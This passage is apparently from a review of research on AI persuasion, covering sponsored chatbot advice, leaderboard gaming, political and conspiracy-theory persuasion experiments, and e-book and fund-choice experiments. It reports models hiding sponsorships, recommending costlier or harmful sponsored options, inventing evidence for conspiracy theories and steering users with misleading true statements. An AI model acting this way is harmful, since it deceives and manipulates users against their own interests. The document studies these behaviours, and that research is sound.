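El and Zou warn that competition between firms could become a race to the bottom, in which one firm starts to mislead customers, its rivals lose business and copy it, and the first firm then goes further. Their experiment covers only the first step. During training, each model competes against its own alternative messages, and afterwards it competes against an untrained version that never changes. No rival responds, so the experiment can't show whether the harm would keep growing or level off after one round.

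The customers don't respond either, because they only choose between two pitches. None of them receives the watch case, finds that it isn't silicone and leaves a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could penalise invented facts. In the theories of competition between advisers, whether competition makes advisers more or less honest depends largely on what users can check, and El and Zou's audience couldn't check anything.

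The experiment does support the narrower worry that a firm that trains its model on audience reactions can win customers from one that doesn't, and that some false claims may slip in even though the firm asked for accurate messages. A better test of competition would have several firms retrain their models against each other over many rounds, with customers who sometimes discover the truth and one firm that refuses to mislead them. It would show whether the honest firm loses its customers or gains those who leave the others.

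When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

### Leaderboards and the votes behind them

AI companies already compete for approval on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes. Its operators found that these votes partly reward style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adjusted the rankings for the length and formatting of answers, and the order changed. The operators suggested that style explained why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the adjustment to emojis and positive tone. They caution that cheerful answers might also be better in other ways, so the adjustment could remove some real quality. A rival leaderboard, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, also corrects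 for length and formatting, and for how long answers take to load.

Corrections like these can remove the advantage an answer gains from a known feature, such as bullet points, but not the advantage a wrong answer gains from a confident argument. Training with Chatbot Arena votes was enough for Wen and colleagues' model to learn to argue convincingly for wrong answers.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused the site of favouring large companies. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models before it released Llama 4, and that companies could choose to publish only their best result. If 27 equally good versions each had a random error of about 10 points in their scores, the highest score would be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while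 83 open-weight models shared 30%. In their own experiment, training on more of this data raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Many of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Arena, which runs the site, replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expected it to disappear as new votes arrived. On the usual scoring scale, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of votes. Arena also objected that the related test used a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge instead of human voters. But it promised to label some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived. Singh and colleagues still called the private testing undisclosed when they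 presented *The Leaderboard Illusion* at the NeurIPS conference later that year.

Arena is probably right that new votes correct a score that was high by luck, but they can't correct for a preference that new voters share with the old ones. A company that tests 27 versions and releases the one with the most votes selects for approval, just as a company does when it trains on ratings. If voters like long and friendly answers, a version that wins by giving them will keep its lead however many votes come in. Arena argues that only a substantial improvement in the model can bring a lasting gain, which is true if improvement means that more people prefer its answers.

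*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and argues that these leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. This is too strong as a general claim, because voters often prefer the accurate answer when they can recognise it. The claim is more plausible for questions that voters can't check before voting.

### Telling models about a sponsor

A provider can also change a model's advice without any training, simply by adding a line to its instructions. Wu and colleagues, whose test of sponsored flights found that most models would recommend the dearer ticket, describe seven conflicts between a user and the company that runs the chatbot. A model could:

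1. recommend an expensive sponsored product over an equally good cheaper one;
2. interrupt a purchase to suggest a sponsor's alternative;
3. praise the sponsor's product more than the facts justify;
4. hide the sponsorship;
5. hide a drawback, such as a high price;
6. send the user to a paid service for a task it could do itself;
7. recommend a sponsor whose product would probably harm the user.

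The tests covered models from seven families: Grok, GPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama. In most tests, a user wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model had instructions to favour certain airlines. The table compares four of the newer models. The last three rows come from a test in which the user had asked to book a flight other than the sponsor's, and they count only replies that mentioned the sponsor's flight. The ranges cover richer and poorer users and different levels of reasoning.

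| | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | 83% | 50% | 37% | 28% |
| Described the sponsored flight more favourably | 93–97% | 18–51% | 3–34% | 0–4% |
| Didn't disclose the sponsorship | 35–38% | 81–99% | 65–74% | 95–100% |
| Left out the price | 0% | 0–9% | 0% | 0% |

No model was the most trustworthy on every measure. Claude recommended the sponsored flight least often but almost never mentioned the sponsorship, while Grok promoted sponsors most and was the most open about it. Some weaker models hid prices much more often, including GPT-3.5, which did so about nine times in ten. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, journey times or stopovers. The bias lay in what the models recommended, praised or left out, so checking only their factual claims would have missed it.

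The differences between models also changed with the task. When students asked for help with a maths problem, every model solved it, but Grok 4.1 Fast added a plug for a sponsored study service in 47% of replies and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%, while the GPT-5 models never did. When a user in financial trouble asked for advice, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsor's payday loan, a short-term loan at very high cost, 71% of the time. Claude almost never did, and the other models tested did at least 60% of the time. In both tasks, the models had been instructed to promote the sponsor only when it was necessary for the user's benefit.

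On average, models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of users with high-status jobs and 49% of poorer users. The gap may not be entirely due to wealth, because the richer users were travelling to concerts, holidays and professional retreats, while the poorer ones had urgent problems with family, housing or work. In a separate test that stated how much money users had, models recommended the more expensive flight 21% of the time to people who could afford only the cheaper one. The size of the sponsor's commission, which varied from 1% to 20%, had a less consistent effect than the user's wealth.

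Wu and colleagues told the models about the sponsors in a prompt, so these rates show how models weigh such an instruction against the user's interests. They don't show whether commercial chatbots receive such instructions, or whether models would favour sponsors without them. A provider could also train a model to favour sponsors, which Wu and colleagues did not test. Users would find this harder to discover than a prompt, which can leak.

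Instructions can also work in the user's favour. When Wu and colleagues told models to consider only the customer's interests, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, though they often did not stop completely. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini instead recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. A company that wants its chatbot to put customers first therefore has to test whether the instruction works on the model it uses.

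## Experiments on argument: how far AI moves beliefs and what happens to accuracy

Researchers can count a model's false claims without an audience, but they need real people to find out whether anyone believes them. Most experiments on AI persuasion follow the same steps:

1. A participant rates how far they agree with a statement, such as one about a government policy, from 0 to 100.
2. A computer assigns them at random either to a conversation with an AI that has instructions to win them over, or to a control group that has no such conversation.
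3. They rate the statement again.

The persuasion effect is the gap between the two groups' average final ratings. Suppose both groups start at 50, and the group that talked to the AI ends at 62 while the control group ends at 52. The effect is 10 points rather than 12, because the control group also moved by 2. Researchers use the first rating to adjust for what each person already thought, which helps them detect small effects. A 10-point effect could mean that everybody moved by 10 points or that one person in five moved by 50, so it isn't the percentage of people who changed sides.

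### What makes AI persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest study of this kind. The researchers had 19 models talk with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, and checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. The average effect across the set-ups they tested was 9.4 points. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word argument written by the same model.

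The researchers then varied the models, their training and their instructions to see what increased the effect.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's original training | 1.6 |
| Reward model picks each reply (two open models) | 2.3 |
| Reward model picks each reply (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Training on the most persuasive earlier conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
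| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The reward model works much like the one in approval training, except that it predicts how far a reply will shift someone's opinion instead of how much they will like it. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the highest-scoring one. Choosing replies this way made a model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

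According to the study's summary, training for persuasion increased the persuasive effect by up to 51% and prompting by up to 27%. The 51% is a best case. Across the two open models, the reward model added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3, or about 32%. The 27% comes from the instruction to use facts and evidence, which raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Some techniques that psychologists recommend did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. They included appeals to the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out people's own experiences.

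Personalisation added little, even when the AI had a participant's starting opinion, their reasons for it and nine facts such as their age and party. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that messages customised for American readers were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) used AI to challenge claims of election fraud in an experiment with 1,802 Republicans. The AI reduced belief in those claims, but tailoring its arguments to people's values made no significant difference. Fears that a chatbot will find the one argument that persuades each person therefore look exaggerated for politics at present, though a chatbot that someone has used for years would have much more information about them.

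The number of factual claims mattered far more. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between set-ups. The contests with expert humans that Clark reported are consistent with this. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI moved people by about 14 points, while elite competitive debaters moved them by 8.3 despite cash prizes and paid research time. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

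### Why accuracy fell as persuasion rose

Most of the claims in the 2025 study were accurate. A model with access to web search rated 81% of them above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and its ratings mostly agreed with those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate:

- The version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.
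- The reward model reduced the open models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.
- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's post-training. OpenAI keeps its methods secret, so outsiders can't tell whether approval training was responsible.

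The researchers also estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. Someone who talked to it would therefore have to tell about 16 accurate claims from 7 inaccurate ones, instead of 5 from 1.

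People seem to be bad at noticing when a persuader's claims are inaccurate. In the contests with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

These results suggest that falsehoods persuade by adding to the apparent evidence, and that being false does not itself make a claim more persuasive. A model that must keep producing facts will run short of accurate ones. In the 2025 study, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. They also told one large model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. But that test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate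 claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

Training on successful conversations made the open models' claims 4.9 points more accurate and left their persuasiveness about the same, so the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy isn't inevitable. Developers who measured only persuasion would have no reason to notice lost accuracy, but they could probably avoid some of that loss by measuring both.

### Candidates in three elections

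People may hold firmer views about a presidential candidate than about a policy they seldom think about. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans talk, before the 2024 election, to an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland in 2025. Participants rated their preference between the two main candidates from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the ratings of people whose AI supported one candidate with those of people whose AI supported the other.

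| | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two groups (points) | 2.9 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Gap when the AI avoided facts and evidence | not tested | 4.2 | 2.2 |

Each gap adds together two shifts in opposite directions, so it isn't directly comparable with an effect measured against a control group. If both AIs were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 1.5 points in the United States and 5 points in the other two countries. People who initially opposed a candidate moved more. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American think tank AEI, puts the effect of the pro-Harris AI on likely Trump voters at 3.9 points.

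The effects were largest where opinions were probably least settled. Lin and colleagues tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise some psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme views on the measure, those who heard the case for a yes vote and those who heard the case for a no vote ended 22.7 points apart.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) compares these results with political advertising, which by a realistic estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's advantage, because the conversations took about eight minutes, while an advert often lasts 30 seconds. A campaign that could hold a voter's attention for eight minutes might do quite well without AI.

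Lin and colleagues told the AI to stick to facts, but in all three countries it made more inaccurate claims when it supported the candidate further to the right. One pro-Trump AI told a story about a mother in Las Vegas whose son had benefited from a school voucher, and a fact-checking model rated the passage 20 out of 100 for accuracy. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models "know" more about one side than the other. Another possibility is that the models repeated claims made by the candidates and their supporters. Either way, a provider with no political motive could give the AIs on both sides the same instructions and still misinform one side's audience more.

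### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that GPT-4 Turbo could talk people out of conspiracy theories. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated none false. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the approach to theories about events that are still unfolding. In the 2024 experiment the AI argued only against the theories, so the results suggest that AI persuasion can make beliefs more accurate but don't show whether the AI succeeded because it was right or because it argued well.

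In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory. In three of the four studies, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. The table shows the average change in belief.

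| | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

The truth had no consistent advantage when the AI was free to lie. One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Standard GPT-4o invented supporting evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. The experiments had no control group, but earlier work found that people who talk to an AI about something unrelated hardly change their belief in a conspiracy theory. The results apply only to undecided people, and committed believers and firm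 sceptics may be harder to persuade.

Debunking did produce more large changes in belief. In the first study, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The difference was larger in what people said they would share. In the last study, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Debunking cut the proportion who would post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude or Grok promoted the theory, that proportion rose by less than 9 points, which could have been due to chance. People may be willing to entertain a doubtful claim privately before they are willing to endorse it publicly.

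### What an instruction to be accurate does

In the third study, Costello and colleagues no longer let GPT-4o invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It became nearly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but remained about as effective at debunking them.

The AI became less persuasive in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations, it did not argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it while setting out the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, it still argued for the theory but was only 64% as effective as standard GPT-4o. By a rough calculation, each change accounts for about half of the drop in persuasiveness, though Costello and colleagues put more weight on the failures to comply.

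This complicates the idea that falsehood is only a by-product of saying more. The number of checkable claims per conversation, averaged over both directions, barely changed when the AI had to be accurate, so quantity doesn't explain why it became less persuasive. The subject matter probably explains it. An honest persuader can find plenty of true facts for either side of most policy questions. But fact-checks rated 91% of the conspiracy theories as false, and an honest persuader has to support a false theory with facts that bear on it less directly.

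Still, models that made more false claims were not always more persuasive. Gemini made the largest share of false claims of any model in the table, but it promoted theories less effectively than Claude, which made less than half that share. Even the most accurate quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations in favour of a theory raised belief by 11.5 points. An AI can mislead people with true statements, which researchers call paltering. For example, it can mention that governments have run secret experiments on their citizens and leave the listener to draw a conclusion about chemtrails.

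A provider can also build the restriction into the model. GPT-5.2 received the same permission to lie as Claude, Grok and Gemini, but it argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it should have promoted it and refused in another 15.6%. Belief fell by 14 points on average. Such a restriction protects users from outsiders who try to misuse the model, but not from a provider that wants to promote a cause, because the provider can train the model differently.

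### How people rated the AI that misled them

In the first two studies, participants rated the AI that misled them more highly than the AI that told them the truth. In the first study, they gave the promoting AI 6.2 and the debunking AI 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 10 for how much new information it provided. They also thought the promoting AI's arguments were stronger and its manner less adversarial, and their trust in AI rose slightly more after talking to it. Participants already half believed the theory, so the promoting AI was partly agreeing with them, and any facts it invented were new to them.

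The finding is uncertain. When Costello and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the AI followed its instructions across all four studies, people rated the debunking AI 0.23 standard deviations higher. The paper doesn't reconcile this with the earlier results. A cautious reading is that people did not reliably rate the AI lower for misleading them, and even that counts against the theory that inaccurate providers will lose users.

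Correction more than reversed the gain in belief. After the first study, participants who had heard the case for a theory were told that the AI might have lied, and a second AI rebutted its false claims one by one. Their belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The chemtrails believer's belief fell from 99% to 10%. But this correction came within minutes, from an AI that had been given the whole earlier conversation and told what the first AI's instructions were. Ordinary users aren't told that an AI might have lied to them, and fact-checkers can't see what a chatbot said in private.

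### Questions with a known answer

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used a quiz to test whether persuasion moved people closer to the truth. An experiment on political opinions can't show this, because there may be no correct answer. Participants chose between two answers to each of ten questions and earned money for correct ones. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for success. The persuaders argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Participants knew that their chat partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

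| | Correct answers | Change from working alone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% | |
| Claude argued for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 |
| Human argued for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 |
| Claude argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 |
| Human argued for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 |

Claude raised quiz takers' accuracy more than human persuaders did when it argued for the right answer, and lowered it more when it argued for the wrong one. Because the harm was larger than the benefit, Claude would have to argue for the right answer on at least 55% of questions for people to do better than they would alone, assuming they responded the same way throughout. For the human persuaders the figure is 50%. The quiz takers could not look anything up, so they depended on their partner more than someone with a search engine would.

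A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not clearly better than humans overall, but it too lowered accuracy more when it argued for wrong answers (17.5 points) than it raised accuracy when it argued for right ones (8.3). Claude's lead over humans narrowed as the quiz went on, mostly because people became warier of it when it was wrong.

Liu and colleagues suspect that Claude's frequent use of words such as "completely" and "totally" made it more persuasive. That doesn't explain the AI's wins against human debaters, who used such words more often than it did.

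### Attention, decay and opposing arguments

All these experiments paid people to take part, and critics object that in ordinary life the same people would skip the argument. Vargiu and Nai point out that in real politics people often choose whether to talk to a persuasive AI, and can ignore it. Hackenburg and colleagues partly answer the objection in the 2025 study, where participants earned their fixed fee after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average. They seem to have found the conversation interesting once it started, though that doesn't show they would have started it without the money.

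People who choose to talk to chatbots may also respond differently. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, but frequent AI users were harder to persuade. Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. A chatbot that offered political arguments in the middle of ordinary advice might meet less resistance.

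Participants may also have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. That effect should disappear by the time of a follow-up survey, but part of the persuasion effect lasted. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contests with expert humans, which had the longest follow-up, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

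The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker for the American election. Lin and colleagues report that about a third of the change remained more than a month later. They calculated this by comparing each person's immediate change with their later change, which also counts people who changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the AI's arguments. When they directly compared the two groups at follow-up, 26% of the original gap remained, or about 0.8 points, and that difference could have been due to chance.

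AI persuasion fades and reaches only some voters, which reduces its effect on an election. Suppose one voter in ten has a conversation with an AI a month before the vote, each conversation shifts opinion by 10 points, and 40% of that shift remains on election day. Average opinion across the electorate then moves by 0.4 points. That could decide a very close race, but only if the other side does not reach as many voters with its own AI.

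None of these experiments had two rival AIs argue with the same person. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments come closest, and they suggest that a prompt reply to specific false claims can undo their effect. An opponent may also succeed by attacking the source instead of the argument. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they saw it as politically biased. ChatGPT was arguing for the consensus among academic economists and had instructions not to fabricate evidence, so attacking the source can also work against accurate advice.

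Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) also note that digital messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. A campaign would struggle to get voters to spend 14 minutes with its chatbot, the typical length of a conversation in the paper's contests. Providers of general chatbots already have people's attention, so even a system less persuasive than the campaign's could have more influence if its provider gave it a political slant.

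## Experiments on selling and financial advice

Unlike changing one's mind about a policy, buying a product or choosing a fund costs money, so experiments with shoppers and savers can show whether AI persuasion still works when people have money to lose. Some of these experiments can also show how much they lose.

### Choosing an e-book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one to receive after the study. The catalogue held 5,495 real titles with an average price of $7.40. Some participants used an ordinary search page. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of three American models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) or two Chinese ones (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it got five matching books, one of them randomly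 chosen to be sponsored. One in five books on the search page was also sponsored.

The researchers compared five ways of promoting the sponsored books:

- Search placement: the search page listed them first, without a label.
- Chat placement: the chatbot showed them first but described every book neutrally.
- Persuasion: the chatbot had instructions to steer people towards them.
- Labelled persuasion: the chatbot had similar instructions, but participants read a warning that it would promote some books, and each of those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
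- Hidden persuasion: the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

Participants then said whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. Their detection score was the percentage of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. They also chose between keeping their book and taking $1 in cash. Finally, the researchers explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again.

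| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after the explanation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 (could be chance) |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, so placement alone had little effect. Judging by the result for chat placement, persuasion redirected nearly half of the readers who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book. The five models were about equally persuasive. Hiding the intent removed about 60% of persuasion's gain over chat placement.

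Only 22.3% of people in the persuasion group noticed any bias, but those who did usually named the right book. The low score in the labelled group is harder to interpret, because some participants may have seen the labels but not regarded open advertising as bias.

The chatbots rarely lied. They described sponsored books at greater length and with more enthusiasm, linked those books to the reader's tastes, and either attached caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. The caveats and flat descriptions were more closely associated with successful persuasion than anything the chatbots said in a sponsored book's favour. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics, but it suggests that an auditor who checked only what a chatbot said about the sponsor's product would miss much of the persuasion.

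### What the readers lost

Between 30% and 39% of participants kept their book instead of taking the dollar, and the differences between groups could have been due to chance. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuaded readers really wanted the books they had chosen. After the explanation, about one in seven people in the persuasion groups who had kept their book switched to the cash. The labelled group showed as much regret as the others, although its members had known from the start that the chatbot would promote some books.

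The readers who followed the chatbot probably lost little, because the sponsored books were drawn at random and so were as suitable on average as the others in each set. But with about 400 people in each group, the dollar test could easily have missed a drop of six or seven points. Nobody had read their book yet, so the chatbot's praise may also have raised what people thought it was worth and hidden a poorer fit.

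Participants also had little at stake. Most preferred $1 to a book that sold for several dollars, and when the researchers offered $2 in a pilot, almost everyone took the cash. People who don't much care which book they get are presumably easier to steer than people choosing a laptop.

The book experiment chose which books to promote at random, whereas real companies may pay most to promote whatever earns them the highest margin. Most models in the sponsored-flight tests went along with such promotion. The book experiment therefore shows how far a chatbot can steer buyers, but not how much this harms them, which depends on what the sponsor is selling. Sellers who don't pay for promotion lose customers whether or not buyers are harmed.

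The 61% figure is also weak evidence about the ads now in ChatGPT. OpenAI says these ads appear below the reply and don't influence it, so they resemble placement more than persuasion. Sales from ChatGPT ads have been weak so far, which is consistent with this comparison. OpenAI's Sponsored Agents, which talk to people after they click on an ad, look more like the persuasion condition.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is more limited. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) links people's AI conversations to their browsing records and concludes that AI assistants can move people towards brands they had not engaged with before. But the recommendations were not randomly assigned, so some of these people may have looked at the brand anyway.

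### Ads written into replies

A provider can also put ads into answers to people who aren't shopping. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that guessed each user's interests and personality from the conversation, picked a related product and worked it into the reply. For example, it could suggest the app MyFitnessPal to someone who wanted a diet and exercise routine. The 179 participants didn't know the study was about advertising. Some got no ads, some unlabelled ads, and some ads with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply.

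Most people who received ads noticed products or brands in the replies, but fewer recognised them as advertising. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link overlooked it, and a handful clicked on it. More people questioned the chatbot or asked it to remove a brand than clicked the link. In *Ads That Talk Back*, a later presentation of the study, one participant complains that the chatbot denied being paid to advertise.

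Participants rated GPT-4o's replies as more helpful and credible when they contained unlabelled ads than when they contained no ads. They trusted the chatbot less when the ads were labelled. Each version had only about 30 users, so these differences are uncertain, and the study measured opinions, not purchases. In a separate test on a smaller model, an AI judge scored replies with ads lower in every category. If the user ratings hold up, a provider that judged its chatbot by user approval could conclude that unlabelled ads had improved it.

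### A choice with a right answer

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, a working paper from the University of Bayreuth, gave people a financial choice in which one option was always worse. Participants first decided how much of 100 units of play money to invest in a share index in each of six periods. They then chose between two fund providers that tracked the same index:

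- Provider A took 2 units from every payment and 9% of the final value.
- Provider B took 6 units from every payment and 3% of the final value.

Someone who invests x units in each period ends up with

(x − fee per payment) × (1 − final fee) × G,

where G depends only on the index and is the same for both providers. A is therefore better for anyone who invests up to 66 units and B for anyone who invests 67 or more, whatever the market does. A chatbot based on GPT-5 mini knew the fees and the amount invested, and had instructions to promote one of the providers, chosen at random. It could easily mislead people without lying, since each provider really does have one lower fee. When the researchers asked the model neutrally for the better provider, it was right 99% of the time.

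| | Chose the better provider when the advice promoted it | Chose the better provider when the advice promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Untrained human adviser on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional human adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better provider. A chatbot with no stated owner raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better provider and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Naming a bank as the chatbot's owner made no detectable difference.

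Counting each unit as £1 gives the cost of a wrong choice in pounds. The index rises by 30% with a probability of 70% and otherwise falls by 10%, so it grows by an average of 18% a period, and G averages 11.14. A saver who invests £100 each period can expect about £1,016 from B (94 × 0.97 × 11.14) and about £994 from A (98 × 0.91 × 11.14), so choosing A costs her about £22. A saver who invests £45 each period loses about £14 by choosing B instead of A.

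The next table combines these costs with the choices of people for whom the same provider was better. It assumes that each saver responds to the chatbot with no stated owner in the same way as the rest of their group.

| | Saver investing £100 | Saver investing £45 |
|---|---|---|
| Better provider | B | A |
| Cost of choosing the other one | £22.28 | £14.48 |
| Chance of choosing well without advice | 87.7% | 28.1% |
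| Chance when the chatbot promotes the better provider | 95.0% | 74.4% |
| Chance when it promotes the worse provider | 48.4% | 15.8% |
| Average gain from good advice | £1.63 | £6.71 |
| Average loss from bad advice | £8.76 | £1.78 |

Good advice helps most, and bad advice does most harm, when people would have chosen differently without it. Greubel and colleagues take this as a sign that financial knowledge may not protect people from a biased chatbot. But larger investors may not have understood the fees much better than anyone else. If everyone simply picked the lower percentage fee, they would choose B, which happens to be right for larger investors.

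In the experiment, 400 units were worth £1, so the £22 mistake cost the participant less than 6 pence. People had little reason to check the chatbot's advice with a calculator, and they might be more careful with their own pension. But real fund fees also look small each year and add up to large sums only over decades.

Investors noticed some difference in quality. Their average satisfaction with the chatbot with no stated owner was 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better provider and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. A provider that sold bad advice would therefore get slightly lower ratings, but most of its customers would still seem fairly content.

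### When a recommendation moves money

Facts were the main source of persuasion in the political experiments, but they may matter less in financial advice. In the South Korean pension experiment, about 37% of the difference between the aggressive and conservative recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios. According to *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, adding a short explanation to the recommendation made no detectable difference. In the Bayreuth study, most investors sent the adviser only one or two messages, and advisers who made a clear recommendation succeeded more often. Some people may want the chatbot to make the decision for them and pay little attention to its reasons.

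In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found that the effect of AI persuasion depends on the subject. They ran experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one option, and others read cards that favoured one option. In a finance task, the conversations persuaded more people than the cards did to switch between a safe fund and a risky one, and to stake a bonus on their choice. In a health task, the conversations didn't clearly increase the number of people who gave up part of a bonus to try a food supplement. Neither fund was objectively better, so the finance task can't show whether anyone was worse off.

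Advice can also fail to change what people do with their money. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT and others with a person. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of conversation changed the amount they gave. People probably have firmer views about giving to charity than about two unfamiliar funds.

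### Human advisers on commission

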